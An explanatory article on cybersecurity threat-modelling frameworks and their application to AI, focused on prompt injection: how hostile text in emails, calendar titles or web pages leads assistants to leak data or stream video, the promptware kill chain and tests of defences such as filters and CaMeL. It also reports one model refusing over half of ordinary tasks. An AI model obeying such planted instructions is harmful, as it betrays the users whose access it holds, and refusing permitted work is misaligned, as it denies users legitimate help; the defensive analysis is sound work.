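# Threat-modelling vocabularies for AI security and their origins in cybersecurity

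## Threat models and the security frameworks AI has borrowed

A threat model describes what someone wants to protect, from whom, how it could be harmed, and what the people responsible will do about it. Software companies write threat models for their products, and network operators for their networks. To write them quickly and to compare attacks, security specialists rely on shared vocabularies, which are the categories and names a framework provides for describing threats. Some are short checklists, while others divide an attack into stages or catalogue hundreds of things that attackers do.

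The best known of these vocabularies are older than the AI systems now in wide use. Specialists have applied them to AI, where they shape how companies defend software, how legislators word statutes and how governments respond when something goes wrong. Borrowing them saved a good deal of work, and also brought in ideas about attacks and faults that people had formed while defending operating systems and office networks.

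### The four questions

Teams usually build a threat model by answering four questions in turn. They ask what they are working on, what can go wrong, how they will respond, and finally whether they have done "a good enough job". The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement by fifteen practitioners, lists these questions under *What is threat modeling?* and defines threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about its security and privacy.

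Adam Shostack, one of the fifteen and a former Microsoft engineer, worked the questions out between 2006 and 2014. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains their plain wording. "Working on" keeps a team to the part of the system it is already changing, where changes are still easy to make. Teams often answer the first question with a diagram of how data flows through the system, though a whiteboard sketch will do. "What can go wrong?" is deliberately loose, so that people with no security training can answer it. The third question avoids the word "fix" because a team may reasonably decide to accept a risk, pass it to someone else or drop the feature that causes it. Shostack disagrees mildly with his colleagues about the fourth question. He prefers "a good job" to "a good enough job" because the weaker phrase draws attention away from long-run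 evidence, such as whether testers and incident reports turn up fewer serious problems over the years.

Threat modelling relies on a few basic terms. NIST, the US standards agency, defines an asset as an item of value to stakeholders, including data, services and reputation as well as hardware. CISA's *Explore Terms*, a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency, defines an attacker as a party acting with malicious intent to compromise an information system. NIST's glossary entry *vulnerability* defines the term as a weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that a threat source could exploit or trigger.

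Security work tries above all to preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST's 2004 *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* describes confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on who may see information, and integrity as guarding against its improper modification or destruction. InterPARES Trust's *NIST FIPS 199 2004* reproduces the standard's definition of a loss of availability as a disruption of access to information or of its use. A leaked payroll file is a loss of confidentiality, a falsified one is a loss of integrity, and a payroll system being down on payday is a loss of availability.

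### STRIDE, the kill chain and ATT&CK

Shostack lists both STRIDE and kill chains as aids to answering the second question, what can go wrong. That description fits STRIDE, an acronym for six kinds of threat and the oldest of the three frameworks that AI security has borrowed most from. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) presented it in *The threats to our products* for Microsoft's product teams to use while designing a product. The article appeared in an internal company journal and, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, did not become public for more than a decade.

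| Threat | What happens | An example from the 1999 article |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone passes as another user or system | A web page imitates the log-on screen and collects passwords |
| Tampering | Someone changes data without authority | An intruder alters data on its way across a network |
| Repudiation | A user can deny an action because nothing proves otherwise | Sensitive files disappear and no log shows who deleted them |
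| Information disclosure | Information reaches people who should not see it | An eavesdropper reads unencrypted traffic |
| Denial of service | A system becomes unavailable or unusable | One process takes up all the processor's time |
| Elevation of privilege | An unprivileged user gains privileged access | Malformed input makes a system run an intruder's code with its own rights |

A team looks through the design for each of the six categories of threat, then checks the implementation for vulnerabilities that would allow those threats, and closes the gaps. Microsoft's blog post *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* points out that each category has its own set of likely remedies, so classifying a threat suggests how to address it. The post also warns that the categories overlap heavily and are not a rigorous classification. For example, an intruder who elevates their privileges can usually tamper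 with data too. This overlap does little harm in a checklist, where a team may simply find the same threat twice, but it matters more when people count threats by category.

Kohnfelder and Garg set aside some problems that they thought software could not fully address. One was administrators misusing their legitimate powers, more often through carelessness than malice, for instance by browsing the web from an account with full rights. Another was "trust abuse", in which a product from a trusted source violates its user's privacy, intentionally or not. In both cases, the party that does the damage already has access. An AI assistant that works with its user's permissions is in much the same position.

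The 1999 article used the image of a chain: attacks often proceed by several steps, and a system is typically no more secure than its weakest link. In 2011 three analysts at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin turned the image round. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, gave the chain to the attacker, who has to complete every link, while the defender needs to break only one. Their concern was what the industry calls advanced persistent threats, meaning well-funded groups that return to the same targets for years in search of military or commercial secrets. The term "kill chain" came from US targeting doctrine, with its steps of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The version for computer intrusions has seven stages:

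1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches and selects targets.
2. Weaponisation: the intruder packs malicious code into something deliverable, such as a PDF.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target, typically by email, website or USB stick.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, usually through a flaw in software, sometimes because a user fell for a trick.
5. Installation: the code sets up a back door that gives the intruder a lasting foothold.
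6. Command and control: the compromised machine contacts the intruder, who can now operate it by hand.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what they came to do, most often copying data out.

Hutchins and his co-authors then took up the third of the four questions. They considered six kinds of response at each stage, also taken from military doctrine: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. For example, a software patch denies exploitation, and a decoy system deceives an intruder who has reached the last stage. The resulting table shows where a company has no defence, and so where to spend money.

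The evidence is three attempted intrusions at Lockheed Martin in March 2009. On 3 March, five people received an email about an aerospace conference, with a PDF that exploited a flaw Adobe had announced but not yet patched. An email the next day came from the same email address, used the same flaw and carried the same back door. The attempt on 23 March had a new sender, new recipients and a PowerPoint file, supposedly about celebrities without make-up, that exploited a flaw unknown to both Microsoft and the defenders. But the intruders reused the back door and connected through the same IP address as on 4 March. The defenders, who had recorded such details, stopped the attempt at delivery.

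The claim that breaking one link stops an attack held for each attempt, but the intruders kept coming back. Repetition gave the defenders their advantage. Hutchins and colleagues argue that intruders must reuse tools and infrastructure to keep their costs down, and that defenders can learn to recognise every reused piece. An intruder who could easily change everything at once would give defenders much less to recognise. The company also chose the case from its own experience to illustrate its method, so the case is weak evidence of how often the method fails. The model spread anyway, and researchers have since drawn up a similar chain for malicious prompts, which they call promptware.

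ATT&CK, the third framework, was built on the expectation that the intruder is already inside. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains it as a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) traces it to a research environment that MITRE set up in 2010 on a live part of its own network. One team imitated known attackers there while another tried to spot them, and both needed the same list of what attackers do. The researchers judged their progress by how well they detected documented behaviour, which is close to the fourth question.

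The catalogue is a table in which each column is a tactic, meaning what the attacker wants at a given point, and the entries beneath it are techniques for achieving it. For example, one tactic is persistence, or keeping access to a system, and one technique for it is to schedule a task that will run the attacker's code again later. A technique that serves several tactics appears under each. Many techniques are divided into sub-techniques, and the entries record which known groups have used them and how. The first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics and dealt mainly with Windows. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under 15 tactics for the version of 13 October 2026, in the section on business systems alone.

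Strom and colleagues warn against treating ATT&CK as a checklist, which is tempting with a list that long, and say that covering every technique is unrealistic. Their example is a standard Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. Intruders run it to find out where they are, so it belongs in the catalogue, but technicians also run it all the time, and an alert on every use would overwhelm analysts. The catalogue is also based on observed attacks, so it reflects what attackers actually do but lags somewhat behind them.

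ATT&CK covers AI partly as a tool that attackers use. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classifies a year of real AI-enabled attacks using ATT&CK's categories, and the October 2026 version of ATT&CK added techniques that concern AI. MITRE has a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems themselves.

### Language models and an office assistant

Most of this attention now goes to AI systems that contain a language model, a program that generates text by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The program computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Its output depends on a very large set of numbers, which an automatic training procedure adjusts first to fit an enormous body of text and then to make the output useful. Programmers do not write these numbers by hand, so reading the code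 does not reveal why the model gave a particular answer.

A model's context window is the text it works from at any moment. The window has a maximum length and must contain everything specific to the current task, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and any documents. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can act as well as answer. To use a tool, the model writes text in an agreed format that names the tool and specifies how to use it. Ordinary software around the model reads this text, runs the tool and puts the result back into the context window, and the cycle repeats.

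An AI office assistant might read an employee's mail, search the company's documents and send messages in the employee's name. If the employee asks it to deal with a supplier's query about an invoice, the software combines the company's instructions, the employee's request and the supplier's email in the model's context window. The model's output calls for a document search, and the software adds the contract it finds to the context window. The model then generates a reply, and the software sends it. The context window now holds text from the company, the employee and an outsider in a single stream of tokens.

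Here the assistant differs from most earlier software. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes that inside a language model there is no distinction between instructions and data, only a next token. Developers can mark which parts of the text are data and train a model to give priority to instructions. Both measures make misuse harder, but he regards them as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology does not have. If the supplier's email contains a sentence telling the assistant to send this year's contracts to another address, the model may well produce the text that makes the software send them. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and call it indirect when, as here, the attacker's text is in something the model reads as part of its work.

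A short threat model of the assistant would start from a diagram showing that anyone who knows the employee's address can put text into the system. The assets are the mail, the documents and the employee's name, since people act on messages that carry it. A stranger's email might draw out confidential files, change the bank details in a reply, or overload the assistant until it is unusable. The company could require the employee to approve every message to a new recipient, and could accept the risk of a garbled summary. To find out whether that was enough, it would have to send the assistant hostile emails and read the logs.

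### What the borrowed frameworks take for granted

STRIDE, the kill chain and ATT&CK all assume that there is an attacker, that the system has a specified correct behaviour, and that someone can locate a flaw and fix it. Each assumption is somewhat weaker than it looks, even in ordinary computing.

The kill chain and ATT&CK depend on an attacker because they describe only an attacker's behaviour. STRIDE is looser, since Kohnfelder and Garg define a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that could have an undesirable effect on a system's resources. Their examples include files deleted by mistake and data corrupted by a division by zero. Several of the definitions that NIST collects also allow for a weakness that someone triggers by accident. The stages and techniques that people use from day to day mostly leave no room for accidents, even though these definitions do.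 If the office assistant confuses two clients with similar names and sends one of them the other's contract, confidentiality is lost just as it would be in a theft, but an analyst would find no reconnaissance or delivery, and no technique to look up.

Calling something a violation requires a specification of correct behaviour. CERT/CC, a long-established centre for handling reports of software flaws, defines a vulnerability in *Vulnerability* as conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". On a file server the policy is largely explicit, since a list says who may open what. Telling an AI assistant to deal with a supplier's query leaves open whether it may quote the contract or copy in a colleague. *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them* (Cheah, 2026), an opinion piece, attributes the difficulty to randomness, arguing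 that STRIDE presupposes deterministic software, whereas generative AI can behave differently on identical trials and so permits only statistical assurances. That is true, but randomness seems the smaller part of the problem. However random the program, a company can forbid its assistant to send contracts to outsiders and count how often it does so anyway. It is much harder to write down in advance every message that would be inappropriate, and most of the policy for an assistant that handles ordinary correspondence is implicit.

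Much of routine software security rests on the belief that flaws can be found and fixed. A vulnerability gets a public number (its CVE), a severity score (its CVSS) and, ideally, a patch. Hutchins and colleagues had already criticised conventional incident response for assuming that every compromise results from a fixable flaw, since their adversaries kept using exploits for which no patch existed. Their alternative still relied on finding and blocking something definite, such as an address or a reused back door, which prompt injection may not offer. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, because a hostile instruction can be phrased in endless ways and the model has no internal boundary to repair. He advises designers to limit what the system can do when an attack succeeds, and to consider not using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable. Cheah adds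 that the attack exploits functionality the developers intended. The office assistant is useful because it can act on what a supplier writes, so a patch that removed this ability would defeat the assistant's purpose.

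## Prompt injection: a name taken from database attacks

The attack in the supplier's email is named after a much older attack on databases. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside, who was experimenting with OpenAI's language model GPT-3, posted examples of text that made it abandon its task. His prompt asked for a translation from English into French, but the text to be translated was an instruction to ignore that request and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again when the prompt warned that the text might contain tricks.

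The next day the software developer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection". His *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) pointed out that companies were already building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed. He saw an obvious parallel with SQL injection, in which programmers make the same mistake with database commands. According to Wikipedia, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had already reported the flaw to OpenAI in May as "command injection". Willison's term caught on quickly. By 16 September Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) was explaining it to hobbyists through the SQL comparison, and people on Twitter were making a recruitment company's GPT-3 bot post nonsense and threats.

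### How databases keep commands and data apart

SQL is a language that programs use to send commands to a database. Suppose a shop's staff type a customer's surname into a box, and the software pastes it into a command that the programmer has mostly written. For Smith, the command becomes `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'Smith'`, which retrieves every record under that name. The quotation marks show where the name begins and ends.

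If someone types O'Brien, the database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark, tries to read "Brien" as part of the command, and reports an error. Here the user has altered the command by accident, but an attacker could do it deliberately by typing a quotation mark followed by a command of their own, which the database might carry out. In Willison's example, the attacker's command deletes the whole table of users.

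Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the command with a gap in it, `WHERE surname = ?`, and sends the surname separately. In effect, the database fixes what the command does before filling the gap, then only compares what was typed with the surnames on file. A search for O'Brien now finds the record, and a command typed into the surname field is treated as a surname that matches no customer.

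Willison wanted the same thing for language models, with one parameter for the instructions and others for named blocks of data. He did not know whether anyone could build it. A reader soon told him that one OpenAI model already had separate fields for instruction and input, and that injection still worked through the input field. Four days after the naming post, he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note to the naming post saying that parameterised prompts were extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with the models then available.

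A database can keep instructions and data apart because its parser checks each command against a fixed grammar and turns it into a list of operations. With a parameterised query, the parser finishes before the database uses the data. A language model has no such step. Instructions and data end up in the same stream of tokens even if they arrived through separate fields, and any markers that label the supplier's email as data are only more tokens.

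The assistant also cannot treat the email purely as data, the way a database can treat a surname that it only compares with other surnames. "Please send the March invoice again" is a request the employee would want the assistant to act on, and it has the same grammatical form as an attack.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, measures how little the labels affect models. The researchers built probes that estimate, from a model's internal state, whom it treats as the source of a passage. Text that sounded like the user's registered as the user's even when it was labelled as tool output. The researchers also planted forged reasoning that resembled the model's own. These attacks succeeded 60% of the time against leading models, up from a baseline near zero, and the degree of role confusion predicted success before the model produced a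 token. In an excerpt in Schneier on Security's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026), the researchers expect defence to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models become able to tell roles apart properly.

### The confusable deputy

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. He had noticed that colleagues with web security experience often assumed the two problems were alike, which would mean that prompt injection also has a proper fix. The history of SQL injection worries him too. Attacks peaked around 2010, by which time a great many websites used databases, and it took a decade of leaks before safer defaults made the flaw rare. Companies are now building generative AI into most of their applications, and he fears a similar wave of breaches that may have no equivalent of the parameterised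 query to end it.

He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into misusing its privileges by someone who lacks them. For example, a backup program may have permission to read every file on a company's server. A clerk who is not allowed to open the payroll tells it to copy the payroll into the clerk's own folder, and the program does so because it checks only its own permissions. A programmer can fix this by making the program check the clerk's permissions as well. The office assistant is also a deputy, since it acts with the employee's access to mail and documents. But the same fix would require knowing who made each request, and that information gets lost in the context window.

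David C therefore tells designers to plan for the worst case, in which anyone who can get text to the model can directly use every tool connected to it. He likes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger cannot search the company's contracts, so the assistant should not be able to search them while handling a stranger's email. He also recommends detailed logs, because attackers usually have to refine an attack, and failed tool calls may reveal them while they are still trying.

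A company that thinks of the supplier's email as an injection will try to keep hostile text away from the model or stop the model from acting on it. It might buy a filter that scans incoming mail and choose a model trained to give priority to the employee's instructions. If it instead thinks of the assistant as a confusable deputy, it will assume that some hostile emails will eventually work, and will limit the damage. It might block the assistant's access to contracts while it handles outside mail, or let it draft replies that only an employee can send.

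### How well filters and training hold

Developers of filters and other defences often reported that almost no attacks got through. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaks. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that the original tests had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated ones. The team used automated attacks that repeatedly revised a text based on the defended system's responses. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

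Two of the defences, which mark or repeat the trusted text in the prompt, let through as few as 1% of one benchmark's fixed attacks but failed against adaptive attacks over 95% of the time. For a model that Meta had trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters tested failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts read like routine office notices, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary mail. In a separate contest, more than 500 people collectively got past every defence they faced.

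The automated attackers had advantages that a stranger emailing the office assistant would lack, including plenty of computing power and, in the filter tests, the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues gave them these advantages because security researchers judge a defence by the strongest attacker it might meet. They still consider filters worth having, because filters are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

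Later results look much better for the defenders. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, but at rates of only 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The competitors could see the whole conversation they were attacking, which real attackers rarely can. The models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

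These percentages are not comparable with those of Nasr and colleagues. The competition counted single attempts by people whose skill varied widely, while the automated attacks could revise a text many times before the researchers scored the result. A rate of 0.5% is still a risk, because it means one success in 200 attempts and emails are free to send. *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (Willison, 2025) calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security. Willison argues that if protection against SQL injection had failed 1% of the time, thieves would have emptied our bank accounts decades ago.

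### What restrictive designs achieve and cost

The simplest restrictions limit which abilities an assistant may combine. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world, because an attacker can then have the agent fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Meta published a similar "Rule of Two" in October 2025, and Willison (2025) reviewed it favourably in *Prompt injection*. Meta's version also covers agents that can change things, such as by deleting files, and requires human supervision or another reliable check when an agent needs all three properties. Willison objected that an agent exposed to hostile text can do damage without private data, and Meta changed the label on its permitted combinations from "safe"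 to "lower risk". The office assistant has all three properties, so under either rule it could not use the company's files to answer a supplier on its own.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google and ETH Zürich, aims to keep more of the assistant's usefulness. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it divides the work between two models. In the office assistant it would go roughly like this:

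1. A privileged model sees the employee's request and a description of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program: fetch the supplier's latest message, extract the invoice number, look up the invoice, draft an answer and send it to the supplier's address on file.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When a step involves interpreting the email, the software passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a result.
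3. The software tracks where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call it can check a policy, for example that text from a contract may go only to people entitled to read it.

If the email contains a request for this year's contracts, the request reaches only the quarantined model. It might spoil the draft or produce the wrong invoice number, but the program has no step for sending contracts, and the email cannot add one.

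*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, while keeping task performance comparable. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work, using 949 attacked tasks per model. They set no policies, so the results below reflect only the effect of separating planning from reading.

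| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures arose because the program has to be complete before any model has read the data. If an ordinary agent opens the email and finds that the supplier also wants a delivery note, it can fetch one. CaMeL can do so only if the privileged model anticipated the request. Employees will often want to give instructions such as "deal with whatever the supplier needs", which are the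 kind CaMeL handles worst.

For the two strongest models, CaMeL lowered performance by 13 points on one benchmark and prevented almost no successful attacks on the other. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's zero as immunity, since the benchmark may not contain the attacks that would work. The main argument for CaMeL is its guarantee, which does not depend on anyone having anticipated the attack. Relying on the model's own caution may also reduce performance. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even with no attack present, possibly because the setting resembled a security test.

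The guarantee also covers only a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent's program pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. All the attacks in the table that still succeeded worked this way. When the researchers made agents pass instructions and data to each other separately, no attack succeeded, but the average share of tasks completed fell by another 3.2 points.

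### Injection and jailbreaking

Many people use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, which is getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Willison (2024) wrote a post to separate the two, and maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection attacks an application built on the model. Willison calls an attack prompt injection only if the application joins untrusted text to its developer's trusted prompt. Nasr and colleagues draw the line slightly differently. In their definitions, a jailbreak defeats the model designer's intentions and an injection defeats the user's. Goodside's translation trick fits only Willison's definition of injection, because the user was the attacker and the translator's developer was the victim.

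An employee who coaxes an office AI assistant into explaining how to make a weapon has jailbroken it, which mostly embarrasses the company that made the model. In a prompt injection, a supplier's email might make the assistant send out the employer's contracts, which harms the employer. Willison finds that developers who confuse the two terms often ignore prompt injection, because they think it means a chatbot reciting a napalm recipe and do not see that as their problem.

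The confusion can also lead a company to rely on the wrong defence. Safety training teaches a model to refuse plainly harmful requests, but an injected instruction may ask for something ordinary. In one of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, the planted text tells an agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary. A model that refuses every question about weapons could still do this. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, a vendor's blog post, criticises products that promise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which attacks they cover. It adds that OWASP's list of risks and MITRE's ATLAS both class jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. This grouping is defensible because both attacks work through crafted input, but it hides differences that matter when choosing a defence.

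Specialists have mixed the terms up as well. Sander Schulhoff, who helped to organise the human attacks for Nasr and colleagues, recounts in Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* how a discussion involving Willison and Goodside changed his mind. Willison partly blames his own choice of words. People tend to guess what a new term means, and to anyone unfamiliar with SQL injection, "prompt injection" sounds like typing a bad prompt into a chatbot. The name therefore misleads newcomers about what the attack is, whereas the experienced engineers who worried David C understand the attack but expect a cure.

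### The case for keeping the name

People would also guess at the meaning of a replacement name, and "confusable deputy" means little to people outside computer security. The existing name is also well established. David C uses it throughout his criticism of the analogy, and so do the researchers who regard injection as only the first stage of a longer attack.

The name also describes the mistake accurately. When someone coined a new term for one variety of the attack in June 2025, Willison (2025) saw no need for it. He wrote that the underlying problem was still that everything reaches the model joined together, as in a classic SQL injection. A web developer who hears this comparison knows which part of a program to check. In the three-agent experiment, the fault was a line of code that pasted a summary into an instruction, much as the shop's software pasted a surname into a command.

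The comparison with database attacks misleads people who expect a fix inside the model, but it has been useful for designing the software around the model. In 2022 Willison asked for one parameter for instructions and others for named blocks of data. The protocol that Peters-Gill and colleagues put between their agents has almost exactly that form, with one field for the instruction and another for a set of named values. Ordinary software rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool.

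## The promptware kill chain

The planted instruction in the three-agent experiment went through several steps before it did any harm, and "prompt injection" names only the first. In January 2026 Oleg Brodt, Elad Feldman, Bruce Schneier and Ben Nassi published a paper that treats the whole sequence as a malware attack. They call the malware promptware, meaning a prompt that does through an application's language model what a malicious program does by running on a computer. Nassi and other collaborators had used the word since 2024.

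The paper's first version had five stages. A revision in February added two more, reconnaissance and command and control, to make seven, the same number as in Lockheed Martin's chain. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, summarised the seven-stage version for the website Lawfare. Nassi (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, announced a talk for May that still used the five-stage chain.

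"The Promptware Kill Chain" compares promptware with script injection, in which an attacker gets a trusted website to pass malicious code to its visitors' browsers. Much the same flaw has had very different results, including Samy, a worm that spread across MySpace in 2005, the theft of card details from British Airways customers in 2018, and the theft of about $120 million in cryptocurrency through the BadgerDAO platform in 2021. The paper likewise classifies an injected prompt by what it ends up doing, for instance as a worm or as spyware. The comparison suits an AI office assistant, which acts with its user's access much as a browser does. It has the same weakness as the comparison with SQL, because web developers can mark text so that a browser only displays it, but nobody can reliably do that for a language model.

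### Seven stages with borrowed names

| Stage | In an ordinary intrusion | In promptware |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The intruder gains a foothold in a network | The attacker's text enters the model's context window |
| Privilege escalation | The intruder gains rights that the system had withheld, such as an administrator's | The text gets the model to do what its training or instructions rule out |
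| Reconnaissance | The intruder studies the target before entering | After entry, the model's own output reveals which files, tools and contacts are within reach |
| Persistence | The intruder's code survives a restart | The text stays in the assistant's memory, or in a mailbox or document that the assistant will read again |
| Command and control | The compromised machine contacts the intruder for orders | The assistant fetches new instructions from the internet |
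| Lateral movement | The intruder moves to other machines on the network | The text reaches other agents, applications, devices or users |
| Actions on objective | The intruder does what they came to do | The assistant leaks data, moves money, runs code or operates a device |

Only reconnaissance, command and control, and actions on objective appear in Lockheed Martin's chain. The other four names are tactics in ATT&CK, and they fit language models unevenly. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey that follows MITRE's usage, describes initial access as an intruder using earlier reconnaissance to get a foothold and run malicious code. In promptware no code needs to run at this point, because the assistant only has to read the supplier's email.

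Of the terms borrowed from cybersecurity, "privilege escalation" has changed most in meaning. An operating system records what each account may do, so an administrator can check whether someone has gained rights. "The Promptware Kill Chain" equates this stage with jailbreaking, which it likens to moving from a standard account to an administrator's. But a jailbroken office assistant, like any confused deputy, has the same permissions as before. The attack changes only how the assistant uses them, and if a malicious request looks ordinary, the assistant may carry it out without being jailbroken.

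The paper's classification stretches the term further. It breaks down 36 incidents and studies by stage, and 33 have an entry under privilege escalation. Only two of these describe a role-playing jailbreak, and a third describes text disguised to get past a model's refusals. Twelve are labelled "control bypass", and ten are labelled "instruction override", which is what Riley Goodside did to GPT-3 in 2022 and what most people mean by prompt injection. In those ten cases, the same piece of text counts as both of the first two stages.

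Schneier and colleagues point out that reconnaissance comes after entry in promptware, whereas in classical malware it typically comes before. This order departs from Lockheed Martin's chain, but less so from ordinary intrusions. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026), which covers using a language model to investigate break-ins, uses an eight-stage attack model in which "internal reconnaissance" follows the initial compromise. Strom and colleagues' example of a Windows command that shows intruders where they are belongs to the same phase. In promptware, the victim's own model does the reconnaissance, which is new. An attacker who plants text on a public website may not know which application will read it, but can include instructions for the model to list its tools and continue from there.

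The chain has no stage for preparation, which attackers still do in advance. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) argues that the strongest prompt attacks begin with patient probing of an application's tools, rules and data formats. In its example, an attacker probes Varda, a fictional AI travel agent, and then tricks it into booking a flight without payment. Varda's attacker is also its user and sees every reply, unlike a stranger who emails somebody else's assistant. Even so, leaving out preparation hides an opportunity for defenders, because failed probes are the traces that David C hopes to find in the logs.

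Command and control of a language model depends on persistence. Ordinary malware can keep running and contact its operator every few minutes, but a model runs only when the application calls it, and then works only from the text in its context window. An attacker can therefore keep sending orders only if something reinserts the instruction to fetch them each time. In the October 2024 demonstration known as ChatGPT ZombAI, a poisoned web page used ChatGPT's memory feature to do this, planting a memory that made ChatGPT check a public page for new instructions whenever a conversation began.

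The only other example in the paper, the Reprompt attack on Microsoft Copilot of January 2026, fits the rule less well. Copilot kept fetching new prompts from the attacker's server, but only within one session, and the paper defines persistence as surviving from one session to another. Its persistence column still lists "session" for this attack. Either the definition is too strict or command and control can happen without persistence.

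### An invitation to a meeting

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked assistants built on Google's Gemini models, using only their own accounts. They list 14 scenarios and carried out most of them. In one, an invitation to a meeting leads a phone to broadcast video of its owner. The 2026 paper divides it up as follows:

1. Initial access: the attacker sends an invitation with an instruction in its title. Depending on the user's settings, Google Calendar may add it automatically. When the user asks about upcoming meetings, the title enters the assistant's context.
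2. Privilege escalation: the title persuades the assistant to take on a new role, that of opening links.
3. Reconnaissance: none, because the attacker already knows the application.
4. Persistence: the invitation stays in the calendar, where the assistant may read it again.
5. Command and control: none.
6. Lateral movement: after the user's next harmless remark, the assistant uses its permissions on the phone to open the video-call application Zoom.
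7. Actions on objective: the phone joins the attacker's meeting and streams video.

Google had built a barrier between the fourth and sixth steps. The assistant consists of several agents, including one for the calendar and one for the phone's applications. Only a central model may start them, and each agent's context is private. But the calendar agent has to report its findings to the central model, and its report included the poisoned title. The protection in the three-agent experiment failed in much the same way.

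The attack covers five stages, but that count depends on labels that changed between the 2025 and 2026 papers. In 2025, Nassi and colleagues called the calendar trick "short-term context poisoning", described it as transient, and put lasting changes to the assistant's memory in a separate class. The 2026 paper, which Nassi co-wrote, classes the same trick as persistence. The 2025 paper also described reaching other agents and applications as escalating privileges beyond those of the agent first compromised. This is close to the term's original meaning, since the attacker gains access to more tools. The 2026 paper classes this step as lateral movement, a term the 2025 paper had also used for the jump to other applications, and applies "privilege escalation" to the assistant's change of role.

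Nassi and colleagues rated 10 of their 14 threats as high risk or worse, with almost all of them "very likely". Their likelihood score averages six factors, such as the equipment and expertise an attacker needs, so it measures how easy an attack is rather than how often anyone tries it. They reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Before they published in August, Google had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers to detect injected text. The researchers estimated, without testing it, that a suitable set of defences would reduce every risk to medium or below, because an attacker would then need months of work and a cluster of specialised processors.

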